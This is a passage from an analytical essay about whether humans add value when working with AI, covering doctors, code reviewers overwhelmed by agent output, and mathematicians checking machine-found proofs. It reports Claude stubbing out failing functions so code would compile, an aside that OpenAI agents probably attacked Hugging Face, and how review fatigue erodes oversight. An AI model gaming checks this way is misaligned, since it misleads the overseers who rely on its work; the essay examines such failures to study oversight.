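CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, about five points better than the physicians who used it. The physicians had an opportunity of 6.5%, close to the 6% in the example, so perfect selection would have made them right 94% of the time. But they kept the right answer on 31 of the 48 questions where they could have corrected CORA, and got 67 wrong that CORA had answered correctly, mostly by sticking to their own mistake. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which was far from the best model available, and a stronger one would probably have left them less to correct.

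People who know less gain more from AI help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students diagnosed written cases, and 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a language model, compared with 32.4% without. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model found the right diagnosis, and none of those without one did. The students benefited greatly, but these results don't show whether they added anything to what the model could do alone.

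Better answers on written cases may also make little difference to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes a trial in Kenya that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide primary care but are not physicians, to work with or without a language model. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI, but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 included 1, meaning no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients in both groups, so any tool would have had little room to improve the results.

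### Whether doctors lose the skill to disagree

The opportunity can also shrink because the doctor gets worse. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

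*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Once they had it, the centres used AI on some days but not others. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations without AI (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4%). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

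The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so we can't be sure the software caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, so the patients may have differed too. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as we would expect if their early rates had been partly luck.

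With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than before the centres introduced it, although the difference was not statistically significant. This is also puzzling if the software helps as much as the randomised trials suggest. A change in patients or workload would explain this well, but so would doctors having stopped looking carefully and waiting for the software to mark something.

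Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, with no significant change. Their odds of detection afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which excludes a fall as large as the Polish study's central estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell back to 36.3%, which after adjustment was no better than where they had started. So they didn't lose skill, but unlike the Go professionals they didn't clearly learn from the machine either. The trial was not randomised,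 and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

A fall in unaided detection might not be a loss overall. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this is safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. In a reply, Budzyń and colleagues, who ran the Polish study, describe it as a way of generating hypotheses. It seems right to treat it that way, especially after the Norwegian results.

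### Automation bias and the attempts to reduce it

A doctor who keeps her skill may still not use it because of *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem. Sánchez reports that wrong advice also misled physicians who had received training in AI.

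The doctor's incentives can make this worse. Allan Tucker, an AI professor quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that a doctor who wrongly overrules the AI has to defend that choice, so agreeing may feel safer. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, although the models can't reliably indicate how uncertain their outputs are. That arrangement would hardly satisfy the tracing condition, which requires the person responsible for a system to understand what it can do.

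One remedy is to have doctors decide before they see the AI's answer, so they have their own view to compare it with. Everett and colleagues tested the AI as both a first opinion and a second opinion. Both helped, but neither clearly made the pair better than the AI alone. All the physicians in the CORA study decided first, but they still gave up their answer 17 of the 48 times they were right and CORA was wrong.

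Designers can also show doctors how confident the AI is or why it gave its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference on average. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a radiology experiment in which a standard AI answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, though either gain could have been due to chance.

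CORA's sources made both its good and bad advice more persuasive. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians resisted its answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. These numbers are small, and the supportive sources were not assigned at random. Still, asking doctors to "check the sources" may not protect them, since a source can appear to support a wrong answer.

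A more radical approach is to divide the work in advance and give each partner the part it does better. Only 3 of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled did this. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the approach helps or hurts.

Breast screening offers better evidence. In Sweden, the MASAI trial compared the usual reading of each mammogram by two radiologists with a system in which AI sorted mammograms by risk, so that most needed only one reader. Sánchez gives the results for 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial did not test the AI alone, so we can't say whether the pair beat the machine, but it shows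 that dividing cases this way can work on a large scale. AI can also do some tasks without a doctor. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI system screened for eye disease with no specialist checking its results, and met the accuracy targets set in advance.

### Complementarity as an engineering problem

People who oversee AI systems face the same problem as these doctors, usually without a later test to show who was right. Shi and colleagues measured how much accuracy could improve in that setting by choosing correctly between human and AI answers. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. The most common answer in groups of three raters was right on 62.5% of the questions, while Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The groups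 were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so always picking the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78%.

Giving the raters AI help removed roughly two-fifths of this opportunity. One method showed them three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence. On questions Sonnet got wrong by itself, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Another method used Google's Gemini to split each question into parts and leave the uncertain ones to the raters. Their accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though their overall accuracy rose slightly. On one set of questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts, so the raters were mostly reviewing its answers.

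Shi and colleagues then tried to choose automatically between the human and AI answers. Across 260 set-ups, even the best selection rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Such a rule needs some sign that the AI is wrong, and the AI's stated confidence is a weak sign. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

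The researchers conclude that complementarity "should be treated as an explicit engineering goal", measured by improvement over the better of the person or the AI working alone. The medical trials support this conclusion, since pairing a capable person with a capable machine usually helps the person but has rarely been enough to produce a pair that beats the machine. The size of the opportunity the researchers found is less certain, because they deliberately chose tasks on which models scored below 70%, and the raters were not specialists. They also did not assign the different kinds of help at random.

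One promising approach is to show people evidence without the AI's verdict, which helped people judge better when to rely on the AI in an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Giving people more time may not be enough. In Shi and colleagues' data, raters often spent much longer on a question when they had AI help but were not consistently more accurate.

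## Software agents: whether human reviewers can keep up

Software companies had people check code long before AI agents wrote it. A programmer who wants to change a shared program opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits, and a colleague reads it before anyone merges it. In this process, called *code review*, the colleague can comment, ask for changes or refuse the edits. This worked partly because people wrote edits no faster than other people could read them. AI now writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by the companies' own accounts, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

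### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company through 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure, and the company paid for AI coding tools without limits.

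Among 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, though AI may not have caused all of it. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues put the gain from AI at 1.46 times, and some stricter methods gave lower estimates.

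| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Multiplying the shares by the totals suggests that each reviewer wrote about 10% more reviews with comments than before, so each person did roughly as much careful reviewing as before. People approved the rest of the added pull requests without comment or did not review them at all. By the same rough calculation, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

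It is harder to say whether this did any damage. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. People who submitted AI-written changes were more likely to open a bug fix within a week, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. These figures are decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they may even mean that much of the earlier human review caught little. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and the study by He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

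Waiting times show why the company let human review shrink. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Company-wide waiting times recovered only because fewer pull requests went through this kind of review. Those who argue that human steps cannot last would expect this outcome, which took less than a year here.

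### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a team has *H* hours for review and receives *N* changes. If it reads a share *r* of them and spends *t* hours on each one it reads, then

*N* × *r* × *t* = *H*, so *r* × *t* = *H*/*N*.

With fixed hours, doubling *N* halves *r* × *t*. A team with 100 hours and 200 changes can spend half an hour on each change. At 400 changes, it can spend fifteen minutes on each, or half an hour on half of them and leave the rest unread. Hiring more reviewers raises *H*, but a company that hires in proportion to its output spends much of what it saved on writing code.

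The team could read a random sample. If a fraction *f* of all changes would fail an inspection, the chance that *n* random inspections find at least one failure is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation to plan what they call comprehension audits. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance, and at 1% the same formula gives 459.

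*N* does not appear in this formula, so a company can double its output without needing more audits to find out whether its staff generally understand their work. Sampling is much worse at catching one particular bad change. A team that reads one change in ten has a one in ten chance of reading the bad one, and if output doubles while the sample stays the same size, the chance falls to one in twenty. The audits are still a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes AI developers prove their understanding before they continue.

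Automated tests can check every change by running the program and comparing the results with answers set in advance. But the team still has to trust that the tests cover what matters. If an AI agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding of the task into both, and the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

AI reviewers can also read everything. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 1,000 past changes to open-source programs. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed, but the agents were not told this. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from a best result of 47.7% five months earlier.

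That agent found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change, so it would have improved on the original reviews. It also missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught in time. In the terms of the medical trials, people could still add something, though the opportunity was shrinking quickly. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on private company code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the rest of the project. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

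A second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers that each miss 28% of bugs would together miss about 8% if their errors were independent, but 28% if they missed the same bugs. Yang and colleagues found that using several agents improved bug detection by only 4.7%, at more than five times the cost. This suggests that the agents' mistakes overlap considerably, although the limit of five comments may also have reduced the gain.

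People can use AI to review faster, and in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. The danger is that reviewers will know the code only through the AI's account of it. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

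### One engineer and a million lines

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is built on it. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, has worked at Anthropic since the company bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes how he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took eleven days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

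The final change added just over a million lines. To read them all in eleven days, Sumner would have had to get through about two lines every second for twelve hours a day. He relied on several other checks:

- For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewing copies saw the edits but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.
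- Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks, had to pass on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running, and nobody deleted or skipped any.
- Sumner read the translation guide, watched the agents' output, checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and compared a lot of the old and new code side by side.

Sumner usually corrected the process rather than the code. At one point he wanted every part of the program to compile, or translate into a form the computer could run. Claude achieved this by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours. This was a real contribution that nobody could have made by approving edits one at a time.

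The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a check that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs any instruction inside the check, but the Rust compiler removes both the check and the instruction from the version that users receive. The program therefore worked in the developers' version but broke for some users, and neither the AI reviewers nor the tests had prevented it. For a change of this size, 19 faults is a very good result. Sumner has an obvious interest in presenting the rewrite favourably, but Willison (2026), a software developer, inspected Claude Code in July and found that it contained the Rust version.

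This case was unusually favourable because the old program showed what the new one should do and the tests could be reused. A team building a new feature has neither advantage. Sumner also understood what he was merging, because the translation kept the structure of a program whose first version he had written by hand over a year. He arguably met the tracing condition even though he had not read most of the code. An engineer who joins Bun now and supervises agents from the first day will not have the experience of writing the program by hand.

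### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised the same concern about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong, which is often the hardest part of the job. Automating the easy parts also removes the practice that used to prepare operators for the hard ones.

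Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Operators also need a sense of what the plant is currently doing. In plants run by hand, some operators came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get it, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

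Watching for rare faults is no easier. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers who approve a software change without comment may likewise not have taken in what they read. By OpenAI's own account, it took about a week in July 2026 to discover that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

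Bainbridge's deepest objection would apply even to a perfectly alert operator. A plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow them in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what the operator should use to judge them.

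Unlike a pilot, a code reviewer can usually leave a pull request until the next day. But the reviewers in He and colleagues' study had too much to look at, whereas Bainbridge's plant operator had too little. It is also uncertain whether programmers lose skill by using AI, as some doctors may have. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. The experiments tested learning a new skill, so they do not show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

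Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and alarms to replace human watchfulness. Companies rarely adopt automation in order to spend more on training, but she concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most training spending because their operators so rarely have to act.

### Remedies for a tired overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to pursue their own goals while approving the agent's actions, judging its results and anticipating what might go wrong. The agent produces plans and logs faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests for permission, users stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as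 approval fatigue. Automation bias, also seen in the medical studies, makes them even more likely to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired people approve whatever plans are fluent and easy to skim, training will reward agents for writing such plans, which are harder to examine properly. Each step is plausible, but the paper gives no measurements of the whole loop.

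Its remedies fall into six groups. Some add friction, such as making people record their own view before they see the agent's. Others save reviewers' attention by asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, or by grouping related actions. Employers could monitor the quality of oversight, for example by checking whether people approve complicated changes as quickly as simple ones. They could also require regular practice without AI, schedule breaks and rotations, and make sure reviewers gain nothing by approving.

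Researchers have tested some of these measures separately. Deciding first had mixed results in the medical trials. Much of the supporting research comes from other kinds of work, such as doctors responding to repeated computer alerts. Two of the monitoring methods are new proposals, including one that tracks whether reviewers ask for more evidence as the stakes rise. The paper reports no trial of the whole package on people supervising agents and calls for such evaluations.

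One remedy, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest, is to plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. But 43 years ago, Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted might reduce this problem, and some extra distrust might be useful, but this needs testing.

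These remedies can improve each review, but most of them also reduce the share of changes that reviewers can cover. Breaks and unaided practice reduce *H*, and more careful reading increases *t*, so coverage falls unless the company produces fewer changes or hires more people. The company that He and colleagues studied chose a target that rewarded merged changes and gave no credit for reading them. Mitchell and colleagues would have employers remove such targets, which seems a sensible place to start because it takes no reviewer time.

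### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, people must be able to monitor a system for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. Article 14 requires designers to make such systems understandable to the people overseeing them, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify well how much those people must understand. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most tools for writing ordinary business software would probably fall outside the high-risk class.

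Suppose the article did cover a coding agent, and an engineer approved its changes every few seconds without reading them. The manufacturer could argue that it had complied, because the article governs system design and the agent was designed to let the engineer inspect, refuse and reverse every change. One could also argue that the agent's speed is a design fault, because an engineer cannot interpret its outputs or notice anomalies if it produces far more than anyone could read, however good the display is. A manufacturer could fix that fault by limiting how much the agent submits for each hour of human review. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but the wording as summarised here does not specify how much time a person must have.

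## Mathematics: what people do when machines find the proofs

Code reviewers can't read everything that AI agents write, and their tests may miss what matters. Mathematicians have a better check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable programming language, however long the proof is, without anyone having to read it. In 2026 AI systems began to produce verified proofs much faster than people could understand them.

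### What AI had proved by December 2026

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials. Several independent mathematicians confirmed the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In August OpenAI published ten more results. It estimated that finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 in computing, according to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, so OpenAI's announcement understated what people contributed.

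On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results among them. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even roughly correct solutions to certain problems. OpenAI supplied computer-checked proofs for many of these results and said the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The physicist Matt Strassler, writing in Planet Musings (2026), a collection of science blogs, found most of the papers "long, technical and extremely difficult to read". He doubts the world has enough experts to verify and summarise them all.

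On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when nothing pushes the fluid from outside. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on. The same day, Alpöge also announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

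### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for real numbers *s* above 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers. In 1859 he conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2. The positions of these zeros limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. If Riemann was right, a standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is wrong by less than

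√*x* ln *x* / 8π

for every *x* above 2,657. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula allows an error of about 1.1 million.

Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for polynomials decades ago. One method, due to Sergei Stepanov, builds a polynomial of degree *d* that has a zero repeated at least *m* times at each of the *N* solutions being counted. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so *N* can't exceed *d*/*m*. The method uses derivatives to detect repeated zeros, but whole numbers don't have derivatives.

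In an announcement quoted at length in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes how he and Claude got round this. Alpöge guided the work from a simpler setting, where two ideas combined well, to the matching one for whole numbers. There they chained together theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, so that each link did the job of one repeated zero. Claude suggested making the chain √*X* links long when studying the primes up to *X*, an idea Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

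His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and Hindustan Times reports his admission that his own summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". We have only his word for who did what, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. But if he wanted credit, he would be unlikely to exaggerate how little he understood.

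Another mathematician had been working on the problem by himself. Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete draft on the same day, after almost 12 years of work without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible, though Masullo said it was in no state to submit, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

### What Lean checks

Alpöge published his proof in Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to check software. Lean is a *proof assistant*, in which people or AI systems write definitions, a statement and a proof precisely enough for a computer to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small section of code, the kernel, checks the proof and rejects any step that doesn't follow from the axioms and the results it has already accepted. Lean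 has had bugs, so programmers have written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

The kernel can't tell whether a statement says what its author meant. Suppose a student wants to prove that there are infinitely many even primes. This is false, since 2 is the only one. Using whole numbers from 0 upwards, she should write that for every *n* there is a *p* that is larger than *n* and is an even prime:

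∀*n* ∃*p*: (*p* > *n*) ∧ (*p* is prime) ∧ (*p* is even).

By mistake she writes that for every *n* there is a *p* such that, *if* *p* is larger than *n*, then *p* is an even prime:

∀*n* ∃*p*: (*p* > *n*) → (*p* is prime ∧ *p* is even).

She can now prove the statement easily by choosing *p* = 0. Because 0 is never larger than *n*, the condition is false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. Lean would accept the proof, and the student could claim that a computer had verified that there are infinitely many even primes.

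Something similar can happen with real claims. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) told a Lean forum that he had formalised a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis and verified it with no gaps. Five minutes later, a reader pointed to a comment in the code that labelled its zeta function a stub, or placeholder. An author can also assume the hard part as an extra axiom. A simple command exposes this, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes, but no command can detect that a statement means the wrong thing.

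In Alpöge's case this danger was small, because other people had written the statement before Claude proved it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified "both the statement and the proof" on 21 November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files and ran several independent checkers. He found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Two of the checkers used on the proof have themselves been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

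Alpöge and Claude also proved a generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which resemble the zeta function, but not for every function to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, still listed the original problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute awards the prize only after a proof has been published, at least two more years have passed and the proof is generally accepted. Given the checks so far, it seems reasonable to treat the hypothesis as proved.

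### The jobs left to people

People might still choose the problems, check the statements, shorten and explain the proofs, and decide which results are worth knowing, though AI already does part of each task.

People chose most of the problems that AI solved in 2026, though this often took little skill. A colleague suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, and anyone could have suggested the Riemann hypothesis. But in August, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed and found a different new result about the zeta function, on a problem no person had picked. Anthropic calls the result an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Choosing an approach is harder than choosing a problem, and people contributed more to it. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster and Alpöge used a method for Navier–Stokes that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered.

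Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed. Forecasts of what AI can't do have a poor record. Zvi reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis 35 days before Alpöge's announcement. People may also get worse at asking questions, though so far this is only a worry. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians find new conjectures by struggling with old ones, so handing that struggle to AI could cut off the supply of new conjectures. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators.

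Checking statements takes far less time than checking proofs, so it is a good use of human attention. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to check a short definition rather than 17 million lines. Software could then compare that definition with the theorem Claude had proved. A new theorem may have no agreed definition to compare with, so someone has to read the translation into Lean. People can make mistakes here. Quanta Magazine describes another of Alpöge's results, the construction of an object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. An AI system may soon detect mismatches between a statement and its translation better than a person does, but it would still need information about which question the person meant to ask.

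For about five days, shortening proofs looked like a job for humans. Alpöge admitted that his code was "full of garbage" and said the 250,000 pages of written proof he had mentioned were a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Volunteers found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code, while the rest built the tools it needed. They could remove only about 8% by deleting unused parts, and their version never compiled.

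On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two rewritten versions, one of about 300,000 lines meant for readers and one of about 76,000. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all the code and documentation while the staff gave direction and suggestions. They expanded the definitions into one long proof, looked for simplifications across the whole proof, and then repackaged it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day, and his software found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

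The popular comparison of 17.4 million lines with 76,000 is slightly unfair, because the smaller count excludes comments and blank lines and the larger one seems to include them. With those lines included, the compact version has about 113,000 lines, still a reduction of more than 99%.

Explaining the proof is taking much longer. When the short versions came out, no mathematician had read them in full. Rubinstein is writing an explanation with help from Claude and two other AI systems. His draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

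Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. She spent weeks working with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra to understand OpenAI's proof. The colleagues included Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. In her announcement in Planet Musings, she writes that OpenAI's write-up is not especially readable. By the end of October she could explain the proof in a two-hour talk built around one new construction, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test". Her explanation is a contribution because it lets other experts learn in an afternoon what took her weeks.

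Machines may come to do this work too. An anonymous early-career mathematician, in another edition of Planet Musings (2026), reports that GPT already does a "phenomenal job" of explaining proofs step by step. This doesn't contradict Moshkovitz, because a model can explain any line a reader asks about without identifying which of several hundred pages contain the new idea. But the two tasks seem similar enough that models will probably be able to find the new idea before long.

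Deciding what is worth knowing depends more on what people want. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory of the strong nuclear force makes mathematical sense. Many reporters thought it had solved a more famous problem, which is why the particles that carry the force never appear alone. Strassler writes that for most experts the actual result deserves a "raised eyebrow", because experiments had already convinced them. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that this kind of judgement will become the scarce skill in mathematics. An AI system could learn to predict which theorems physicists will care about, but whether its predictions were right would still depend on what physicists care about.

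But good judgement doesn't give mathematicians much control. Willison quotes Tao's warning that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to "flatten it". Whoever saw the problem's promise then loses the chance to develop it, and has a reason to keep quiet next time. The companies also decide what to publish. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in late November that he was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back one or more major results in cryptography. He cited several reliable sources but had not seen the details, according to Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SHIT* (2026). If he is right, a few companies know something about the security of everyone's messages and payments that the public doesn't.

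### Whether understanding is the point

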